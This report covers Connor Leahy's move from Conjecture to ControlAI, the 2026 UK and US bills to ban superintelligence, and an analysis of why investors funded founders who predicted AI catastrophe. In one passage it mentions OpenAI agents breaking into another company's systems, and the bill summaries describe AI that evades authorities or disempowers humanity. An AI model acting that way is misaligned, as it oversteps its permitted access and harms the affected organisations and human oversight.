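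In March, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, and colleagues from several parties proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it would let ministers order British data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. It would also put a definition of superintelligence into law, possibly for the first time anywhere. More than ten MPs backed the amendment, but it is unclear what became of it.

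The Canadian Parliament held hearings on AI risk, which ControlAI says its work helped bring about. Miotti and Leahy both gave evidence, and Leahy was probably still running Conjecture at the time.

### Leahy's move in March 2026

Leahy announced his new job and the end of Conjecture in a retrospective on the company in his personal newsletter. ControlAI confirms that he is its US director and leads its work there. The group was then planning a large expansion in the United States, where it had only begun briefing members of Congress and their staff in mid-2025.

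He continued his public work, giving evidence to a Canadian Senate committee in April and discussing extinction on Al Jazeera in May. By the autumn, ControlAI had given more than 100 briefings in Congress and helped people send over 195,000 messages to their representatives. The number of people who sent them was much smaller. When the total was about 160,000 messages in Britain and the United States, they had come from some 30,000 people, an average of more than five each.

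### The two bills of September 2026

Within three weeks in September 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States introduced bills to ban superintelligence. Perrigo reported in TIME that ControlAI had written the British bill and consulted on the American one. Wired reported the next day that Leahy's American division had "provided input" on the American bill.

| | United Kingdom | United States |
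|---|---|---|
| **Title** | Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
| **Sponsors** | Alex Sobel | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar |
| **Introduced** | 8 September | 23 September |
| **AI it would ban** | Systems that could seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the authorities | Systems that exceed people in most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity |
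| **Other advanced AI** | Monitoring and restriction of systems that could lead to superintelligence | A pause until a new federal department has set safety rules |
| **Penalties** | Large fines or prison | Up to 20 years in prison for people; a "corporate death penalty" for companies |
| **Other countries** | A duty on the government to seek a global ban | A policy of seeking international agreements and using export controls |

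ControlAI published the text of the British bill, and its *UK ASI Draft Bill* names Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, as having helped to write it. The law firm Pinsent Masons credited ControlAI with the text in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, and Sobel thanked the group in the House of Commons.

ControlAI's part in the American bill is less clear. By May 2026 it claimed to have written draft bills for both countries, but that does not show how much of its American draft Sanders and Casar used. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, does not mention any outside group. Unlike the British bill, the American one would also create a federal department and pause other advanced AI, so the sponsors evidently had priorities of their own.

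Sanders and Casar changed how they described the ban before they introduced it. On 3 September, their summary *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covered any AI that matched or exceeded people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some people would say existing chatbots already come close to that. The release that accompanied the bill, published in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covered only AI that exceeded people across most domains. Both were summaries rather than legal text, but the difference matters because a broad definition could ban products already on sale, while a narrow one could apply only after a company had built the AI the ban was meant to prevent.

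Neither bill is likely to become law soon. British bills proposed by individual MPs rarely pass without government support, and Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support Sobel's bill, though ministers were looking at narrower measures on national security. Sobel argued that his bill would at least make the government face the threat, and he wanted the government to take up the subject when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

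Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent US politician to propose an outright ban. Republicans controlled Congress, and the day before the bill was introduced, President Trump had told the United Nations that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI. The bill drew some support within the industry. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* quoted an OpenAI safety researcher who backed it, and a Google DeepMind engineer, speaking for himself, who thought the current path would most likely end in catastrophe. As of early October, no vote on either bill was known.

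The timing also helped. AI agents from OpenAI had broken into another company's systems that summer, and Sanders's office mentioned the incident near the top of its announcement. ControlAI had the British text ready when politicians became more interested, but it was not solely responsible for their interest.

### Who pays for the campaign

ControlAI does not publish its budget or a list of donors. Its British company files the brief accounts allowed for very small companies, which leave out income and spending. In the United States it is a 501(c)(4), a tax category for nonprofits that promote social welfare. Such a group can lobby without the limits that apply to American charities and does not have to name its donors publicly, but donors cannot deduct their gifts from their taxes.

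The only donor the press has named is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype. The *Guardian* described him in September 2026 as funding ControlAI. Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI* had listed him among the campaign's backers the previous December, though "backing" could mean public support rather than money. Nobody has published an amount, so his share of the campaign's funding is unknown. It is unclear whether Conjecture ever gave ControlAI money.

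Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, so ControlAI may depend partly on someone who profits from a company that its campaign would restrict. A ban on superintelligence would limit Anthropic as well as its competitors, and the American bill would also pause Anthropic's work on more advanced models. If Tallinn still has a stake, the campaign's success would probably cost him money. In October 2025, he also signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. His donations are easier to explain by that belief than by a wish to protect his investment from competitors.

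### Why a campaign cannot sell shares

If governments prohibit superintelligence, everybody benefits, including people who never paid for the campaign. ControlAI therefore can't charge for achieving a ban, and anyone who invested in the organisation would own a share of something with no revenue from customers.

The British company could not sell shares anyway, because it is limited by guarantee. It has members instead of shareholders, and they promise to pay a small sum towards its debts if it closes. Having no shareholders makes fundraising harder in one way, since donors cannot profit. But nobody can buy the group or demand a return, and it does not have to grow unless its donors and managers think growth would help.

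A ban could also cost technology investors money on their other investments. Gross, one of Conjecture's first backers, co-founded the AI company Safe Superintelligence in 2024. A year later he and Friedman, another backer, joined Meta's new superintelligence laboratory to help build the technology that Leahy wants governments to prohibit.

Conjecture was a less awkward case, because it sold software that it hoped would be safer than its competitors' and could have gained from strict rules. Leahy still could not simply have turned it into a campaign group, because British company directors must try to make the company succeed for the benefit of its shareholders unless its articles give it another purpose. Closing the company and joining a nonprofit kept campaigning separate from running a business.

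None of the investors named at Conjecture's launch seems to have commented publicly on the closure or on Leahy's new job. They may not have been able to prevent either, because the founders controlled the votes. Their silence could mean approval, irritation or indifference, and several were rich enough that losing the money would have mattered little to them.

### Conviction or a stalled business

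The founders' beliefs explain the move well. Leahy was so pessimistic about alignment in 2022 that he had good reason to want the extra time a ban would provide. Conjecture's executives were already calling for a ban in June 2023, and Leahy was working with ControlAI by that autumn, when the company still had plenty of cash, so he did not start campaigning because the money ran out.

His choice of job is further evidence. In 2026 he joined a small nonprofit that opposed the AI companies' plans. Those companies were paying a lot for experienced staff, and a founder who had trained large language models could probably have got a much better-paid job at one of them.

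But these beliefs do not explain why Leahy waited until March 2026 to join ControlAI. If he had thought in 2023 that only governments could prevent a catastrophe, he could have joined then. He remained chief executive for more than two years while Conjecture's products failed to catch on and its cash ran down. In December 2024 he was still asking for money to train a model. He apparently thought Conjecture's research was worth funding until the company could no longer pay for it.

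Some of the delay has an innocent explanation. In 2023 Leahy could campaign without leaving Conjecture, because Miotti was running ControlAI, and a chief executive whose own company built AI may have been more persuasive than a full-time activist. He also had employees and investors to consider. The job he took in 2026 did not exist in 2023, when ControlAI was new and had not begun to brief Congress. By early 2026 it had the support of more than 110 British lawmakers and was expanding in America, just as Conjecture was winding down.

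Leahy probably moved to campaigning out of conviction, and the timing probably depended largely on money. If Conjecture had sold enough software to pay for its research, he would probably have gone on doing both jobs, as he had since 2023. It is less clear whether more money would have made him less interested in a ban. His co-founder Alfour helped start ControlAI within eighteen months of Conjecture's launch, before the product plan had clearly failed, so the founders had probably begun to lose faith in research alone while they still had money for it.

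## Whether investors rewarded high estimates of catastrophe

Conjecture's first backers invested months before its founders made their bluntest public warnings and years before Leahy left for a campaign group. There are four plausible explanations for why technology investors would fund people who expected disaster. More than one may apply, since at least eight people invested and each may have had several reasons.

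The founders' warnings may have attracted investors. A founder who warns that AI could end civilisation is also claiming that AI will be powerful enough to do so, and an investor may hear that as a sales pitch. Critics of the AI industry often accuse its leaders of using fear in this way. Investors may instead have wanted people who could build large language models, and tolerated their warnings. They may have shared the founders' fear and wanted somebody to work on alignment. Or they may not have asked what the founders thought about extinction, or not have cared.

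Each explanation predicts something about who would invest, when they would do it and whether they would do it again.

| Explanation | Who would invest | When | Whether they would invest again |
|---|---|---|---|
| They paid for alarm | People who follow publicity about AI, whether or not they know the field | As the founders' warnings became louder and better known | Yes, as long as the warnings drew attention |
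| They paid for the team | People who know the technology and the founders' earlier work | Early, while few such teams existed outside the large laboratories | Only if the team kept its lead or found customers |
| They shared the concern | People with other investments or donations in AI safety | At any time, especially when research was short of money | Yes, even if profits looked unlikely |
| They did not ask | People who make many quick investments | Whenever a plausible company was raising money | Only if the company showed ordinary signs of growth |

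### What a catastrophe estimate is worth to an investor

A simple model illustrates how an investor could sensibly ignore a founder's estimate. It was made for this comparison and does not come from any of the investors or critics.

Let p be the probability of a catastrophe that destroys every investment. Let R be what an investor expects to get back for each pound if there is no catastrophe, averaged over all the ways the company might turn out. The investor's expected return is (1 − p) × R. The factor (1 − p) is the same for every company, so the company with the higher R is the better investment whatever p is.

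Suppose R is 3 for a company that builds language models and 2.5 for one that sells accounting software. The language-model company returns 20% more whether p is 0.1 or 0.7. An investor who puts the risk at 10% and a founder who puts it at 70% can therefore agree that the language-model company is the better choice without discussing why they disagree about the risk.

Unlike an investor choosing between companies, a donor funding work to reduce the risk needs to know how likely the catastrophe is. A research project that would remove one thousandth of the risk, whatever its size, does seven times as much good if the probability of catastrophe is 70% as it does if the probability is 10%.

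| | p = 0.1 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return on £1 in the language-model company (R = 3) | £2.70 | £0.90 |
| Expected return on £1 in the accounting company (R = 2.5) | £2.25 | £0.75 |
| Expected value of £1 left in the bank (R = 1) | £0.90 | £0.30 |
| Value of £1 spent today | £1.00 | £1.00 |
| Fall in p from a grant that removes a thousandth of the risk | 0.01 percentage points | 0.07 percentage points |

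The model breaks down in several ways, and some of them matter for Conjecture.

It compares investments only with each other. At p = 0.7 the better company is expected to return £0.90 for every pound invested, so an investor who believed Conjecture's staff would do better to spend the money or give it away. Friedman and Gross kept investing in AI companies after 2022, which suggests that they did not believe the staff's figures. This is only weak evidence, because very rich people can't easily spend everything they have.

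The model also assumes that investors hold their shares until the catastrophe. An investor who expects AGI in 2030 can try to sell in 2027, and p then hardly matters if the buyer is less worried.

R can depend on what the founders believe. Founders who think AI is dangerous may hold back from building it, as Conjecture's did when they promised not to push the state of the art and kept their models private by default. If this caution cut the language-model company's R from 3 to 2, the accounting company would become the better investment at any value of p. Keeping its models private probably did Conjecture little harm, since most companies do the same. Its promise to stay behind the leaders hurt it more, because it hoped to sell products built on its own models.

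Fear could also raise R. Customers and governments might become more willing to pay for safe AI as the danger grew, and a company that had prepared for this would then do well if there was no catastrophe. An investor attracted by the founders' alarm would also estimate a higher R, taking the alarm as a sign of what the technology could do. An investor who shared the founders' concern would value a lower p for its own sake, as a donor would, in addition to the expected profit.

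The calculation for grants is also fragile, because it assumes that research removes a fixed share of the danger however great the danger is. If research instead cuts the odds of catastrophe, p/(1 − p), by 1%, the probability p falls by about 0.09 percentage points when p is 0.1, 0.21 when it is 0.7 and 0.09 when it is 0.9. A donor who puts the probability at 0.9 would then have as little reason to give as one who puts it at 0.1.

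### What the backers have said

Hogarth explained the investment in Conjecture by calling alignment a major unsolved challenge that could "be a major enabler of progress across the field", which combined concern about the danger with a commercial argument. His firm, Plural, wrote that there was "a real risk" that a machine more intelligent than people would not share their preferences. It also introduced Alfour and Black as leading researchers in the safety of large language models, which overstated Alfour's experience, since he had spent most of his career on cryptocurrency. Venture firms write such pages to present their investments well, so the space given to the danger, the commercial case and the founders is weak evidence of why they invested.

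Hogarth's other public statements suggest his concern was real. In April 2023 he published an essay in the *Financial Times* about the race to build what he called "God-like AI". Futurism reported that his shock had gradually turned to anger as he thought about the world his four-year-old son might grow up in. He thought it deeply wrong that a few private companies could make decisions affecting every life on Earth without democratic oversight. He also admitted that he was part of the community he was criticising, having invested in more than 50 AI start-ups.

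Concern did not determine all of his investments. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, he held shares in Stability AI as well as Conjecture and Anthropic. Stability published most of its models for anyone to use, while Conjecture kept its own private. An investor who chose companies only for their approach to safety would be unlikely to pick both. He also invested in so many start-ups that he may have spent little time on some of them, which would fit the explanation that investors did not ask.

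Friedman is the best example of an investor who valued the team. In March 2023, about a year after Conjecture's launch, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that GPT-3 "really blew my mind" when it came out in 2020. He was running GitHub at the time and immediately thought it had to build products with the model. The first prototype, a chatbot for programmers, gave an excellent answer about a quarter of the time and a useless or wrong one the rest of the time. His engineers tried several other designs over four or five months before settling on Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. More than 60% of the people who installed an early version were still using it 30 days later.

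Friedman therefore knew how hard it was to make a product from a language model, and how much such a product could be worth. He also said that a talented programmer without connections can contribute to open-source projects and quickly earn a worldwide reputation that companies recognise. Leahy and Black had done something very similar at EleutherAI, which Friedman later sponsored. But he was speaking generally, and added that machine-learning researchers earn their reputations more through papers than through code. The 2023 critics had noted his public scepticism about AI safety, so he probably did not invest because he shared the founders' fear.

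Gross's views are harder to determine. He and Friedman gave several joint interviews to the technology newsletter Stratechery. The summaries in Stratechery's *Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross* mention ChatGPT, Apple's opportunities, chip supply, a possible investment bubble and the spread of AI to more people. They do not mention extinction, but they are only a few lines long and could easily have left it out. Gross later co-founded a company with "safety" in its name, so he evidently saw either a danger in AI or a market for AI safety.

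The four best-known Silicon Valley backers, Friedman, Gross and the Collison brothers, also appeared together on stage at Stripe. In *Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross in conversation with John and Patrick Collison*, one of them recalled declaring the previous day "day 119 of the singularity". The singularity is the point at which technology advances too fast for people to predict what comes next. Conjecture's staff expected something similar and feared it, but the remark sounds like a joke. Of the other three investors, Karpathy could judge the founders' models, Breitman knew Alfour's business, and Bankman-Fried's foundation paid for AI safety work, which makes him the most likely of the seven to have shared Conjecture's concern.

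In *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*, the founders wrote that their existing investors supported the company's mission, and that appealing to more investors would make it easier to choose others who did. Staff told Hobbhahn much the same about the investors, but the critics doubted it. Founders have an obvious reason to say this at a launch, and investors can support a mission without sharing the founders' fear of catastrophe.

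### When they invested and whether they came back

The timing best fits the explanation that investors were backing the team. EleutherAI had released its largest model only two months before Conjecture announced its backers. Very few people outside the large laboratories had trained a language model of that size, and two of Conjecture's three founders were among them. ChatGPT did not yet exist, so investors needed to know something about language models to see the team's value.

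At that point, Conjecture had expressed little alarm in public for investors to reward. Leahy had called AI an existential threat in interviews, but his "I expect to die" remark, the staff survey and his television appearances all came later. Investors may have heard plainer language in private. In the thread that adamShimi opened, Leahy based his case for products on the same belief in very fast progress as his fears, so an investor could accept that case without sharing the fears.

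If alarm attracted money, 2023 should have been Conjecture's best year for fundraising, because Leahy was on television and in the newspapers and ChatGPT had set off a rush to invest in AI. Yet the critics reported that the company's growth slowed that year because it could not raise enough. However, its accounts suggest that it had received considerably more than $10 million by the end of 2023. If the directories' figure of $25 million is right, as much as $15 million may have arrived while the warnings were most prominent. That money is the best argument that alarm attracted investors, but nobody has published its date or source, and it could equally have come from investors who had already promised it in 2022.

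Whether the original backers invested again is also unclear. Bankman-Fried could not have done so after November 2022. When Hogarth became chair of the taskforce in June 2023, he agreed to stay out of Plural's decisions about companies within its work, and he sold his shares, as required. TeaserClub's *Plural Platform*, an unconfirmed directory entry, dates Plural's investment in Conjecture to a seed round in 2022. If it is correct, Hogarth had about a year to invest more. None of the other six backers is known to have invested again.

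This counts somewhat against the idea that investors funded Conjecture because they shared its concern about catastrophe. People who feared a catastrophe and thought Conjecture could help prevent it had a good reason to keep funding it when its products disappointed. Investors sympathetic to effective altruism had the same reason to fund it but, according to the critics, mostly declined, though they may have thought Conjecture was the wrong company to prevent a catastrophe.

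Leahy described the investors as "laissez-faire", which fits the idea that they did not ask about the founders' views. They let the founders keep control of the board and did not insist on a main product. But investors who badly wanted a particular team would also have accepted those terms, especially in 2021 and early 2022, when money for start-ups was plentiful. Leahy talked about AI risk constantly, so it is hard to believe that none of them knew what the founders thought. More likely, some knew and did not think it affected the investment, as the model would predict.

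### Comparison with other companies

The closest comparison with Conjecture is Stability AI, which also grew out of EleutherAI. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, recruited much of his first team from the EleutherAI server. In February 2023 he said EleutherAI had basically split in two, with people working on AI's abilities at Stability and people working on alignment at Conjecture. Stability raised about $100 million in 2022, roughly ten times what Conjecture received that year.

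The main difference was probably the product. Stability had released Stable Diffusion, a popular program that makes images from written descriptions, in August 2022, whereas Conjecture had nothing to sell until the following year. So the comparison does not show that Leahy's warnings put investors off. But Stability was not particularly known for warning of catastrophe and raised far more from a similar pool of investors, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors rewarded such warnings.

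Three other companies have presented themselves as safety companies and raised large sums from investors.

| Company | Early funding | Stated view of the danger | Later standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | About $10 million in 2022 | Staff median of 80% for AI catastrophe in 2023 | Began winding down in 2026 |
| Anthropic | $124 million in 2021 and $580 million in 2022 | Its chief executive put the chance of a civilisation-scale disaster at 10% to 25% in 2023 | In talks at a valuation of $350 billion in January 2026 |
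| Safe Superintelligence | $1 billion in 2024 and a reported $2 billion in 2025 | Regards safe superintelligence as the most important technical problem of the time, with no figure for the risk | Reported valuation of $32 billion in 2025 |
| Goodfire | $7 million in 2024 and $50 million in 2025 | Concentrates on understanding and controlling models more than on extinction | Valuation of about $1.25 billion in early 2026 |

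Anthropic announced its $580 million round the same month Conjecture launched. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several colleagues had left OpenAI to start the company after what The Irish Times (2026) described as a clash with Altman over OpenAI's direction and AI guardrails. Many of the early investors shared their concern. Tallinn led the first round, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Good Ventures, also invested. Bankman-Fried led the next, and his trading firm provided most of the money.

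Sympathetic investors did fund alignment on a large scale, but the money went to people at Anthropic who had led the work on GPT-3. Within months, some of the same circle turned Conjecture down for far smaller sums. The two companies had similar worries about AI, though Conjecture's staff gave much higher estimates of the chance of catastrophe than Amodei did. The clearest difference was their technical record. Anthropic also planned to build models at the front of the field, which gave investors a better chance of a large return than Conjecture's promise to stay behind it.

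Commercial investors later funded Anthropic despite its alarm about AI. The reporter Kevin Roose visited in the summer of 2023 and found that dread dominated his conversations there, according to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion that September. In January 2026 Amodei warned that the world was considerably closer to real danger than it had been in 2023. The Irish Times reported this alongside the news that Anthropic was discussing a round of at least $25 billion with Microsoft, Nvidia, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund and several investment firms. By then Anthropic had a successful business, so these investors had many other reasons to invest.

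Safe Superintelligence at first seems a harder case for the team explanation, because it had only about ten employees and no product when it raised its first billion dollars. Gross founded it in 2024 with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and Daniel Levy. They planned to build only a safe superintelligence and to shield the work from short-term commercial pressure. Investors had almost nothing to judge except the founders and their goal, which could also prove enormously profitable.

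One of those investors was Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture firm. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen had published an essay in June 2023 that ridiculed the fear of AI wiping out humanity and compared the people who held it to a doomsday cult. The firm presumably invested to back a famous researcher, and was willing to ignore the safety mission or treat it as harmless. Gross and Friedman's investment partnership also took part, so two of Conjecture's first backers helped fund a company that set out to build superintelligence directly. The company had still not released a product when Gross left it for Meta.

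Goodfire sells tools for seeing and changing what happens inside AI models. Its early products relied on sparse autoencoders, the method that Conjecture had dropped, and Sharkey later joined Goodfire. Venture firms funded this research when Goodfire pitched it as a way for customers to understand and improve their models, with far less emphasis on extinction. Conjecture might have raised money more easily if it had kept its interpretability team, although in 2022 the method was untested on large commercial models and hardly anyone was asking to buy it.

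Of these companies, the one with the highest stated estimate of catastrophe raised less from investors than any other except Goodfire in its first round. Investors funded celebrated researchers, popular products and techniques with obvious customers. The sums are not directly comparable, because investors were far more generous towards AI companies in 2024 than at the start of 2022, and California has more investors than London. But Anthropic and Stability fit the same pattern, and they raised their money in the same year as Conjecture.

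### How little one company can prove

All of these companies found investors. Determining whether alarm attracts investment would also require evidence about alarmed founders who failed to raise money and equally skilled founders who were not alarmed. Failed fundraising seldom becomes public, so a list of well-known safety companies makes alarm look more compatible with investment than it is.

The seven named backers are also weaker evidence than they appear, because they may reflect four or five separate decisions, including Hogarth's. Friedman and Gross invested together, the Collisons are brothers who ran the same company, and all four knew each other, so one introduction could have brought them all in.

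Suppose someone first thought the four explanations equally likely, then judged the known facts to be twice as likely if investors paid for the team as under any of the other three. The probability of the team explanation would rise from 25% to 40%, making it the most likely, but there would still be a 60% chance that one of the others was the main reason. The calculation also assumes that all the investors had the same reason, which they probably did not. Hogarth's words and career suggest shared concern mixed with a commercial interest, while Friedman's suggest that he invested because of the team.

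Notes that investors made in 2021 and 2022 would be much more useful than further comparisons. Conjecture's presentation to them would also help show whether the founders opened with the danger or left it out.

### Rewards other than money

The founders' high estimates of catastrophe brought them attention much more clearly than they brought them money. An investor comparing two companies can ignore the probability of catastrophe because it applies equally to both. A journalist or podcast host choosing a guest has a reason to prefer the founder who predicts a 70% chance of disaster over one who predicts 5%, because the higher number makes a better story.

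In June 2023, when the critics were publishing their review, Leahy was the guest on Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023). The host, Spencer Greenberg, asked him why the danger might come soon, and Leahy also explained cognitive emulation to listeners who had probably never heard of the company. Alfour later went on the same podcast. Asked whether AI was going to ruin everything, he said that "the most likely answer is yes, unfortunately", and added that people could do a lot to avoid it. This is his plainest known public answer, though he did not put a number on it. Leahy also appeared in Metacast's *The AI Doomers*, a documentary podcast on the history of the movement, with Nate Soares, co-author of a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. The episode's notes linked to Conjecture.

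Publicity of this kind can help a company recruit and find customers. It can also hurt sales, since a bank or an insurer may hesitate to buy software from someone best known for predicting the end of the world. Conjecture's weak sales are not good evidence of this harm, because its products had other problems that could explain them.

Hogarth published his essay warning about AI in April 2023, and two months later the British government chose him to lead its AI taskforce. He had other qualifications, including long experience of investing in AI companies, but the essay had shown ministers that he took the danger seriously.

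Having to sell his shares to take the job probably cost him a great deal. The shares were priced at Anthropic's mid-2023 valuation of around $4 billion, and talks in January 2026 valued the company at $350 billion. Later funding rounds would have diluted his stake, but he still gave up a gain of many times its value. He could not have known that Anthropic would grow so much, but he knew he was leaving the most promising companies in a fast-growing industry for a public post. Someone who cared only about returns would probably have declined.

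Leahy also gained access when he was invited to the government's summit that November and later gave evidence to Canadian legislators. There is no sign that the attention brought the company another investor. It probably helped Leahy more with his next job, because ControlAI needed someone politicians and journalists already knew.
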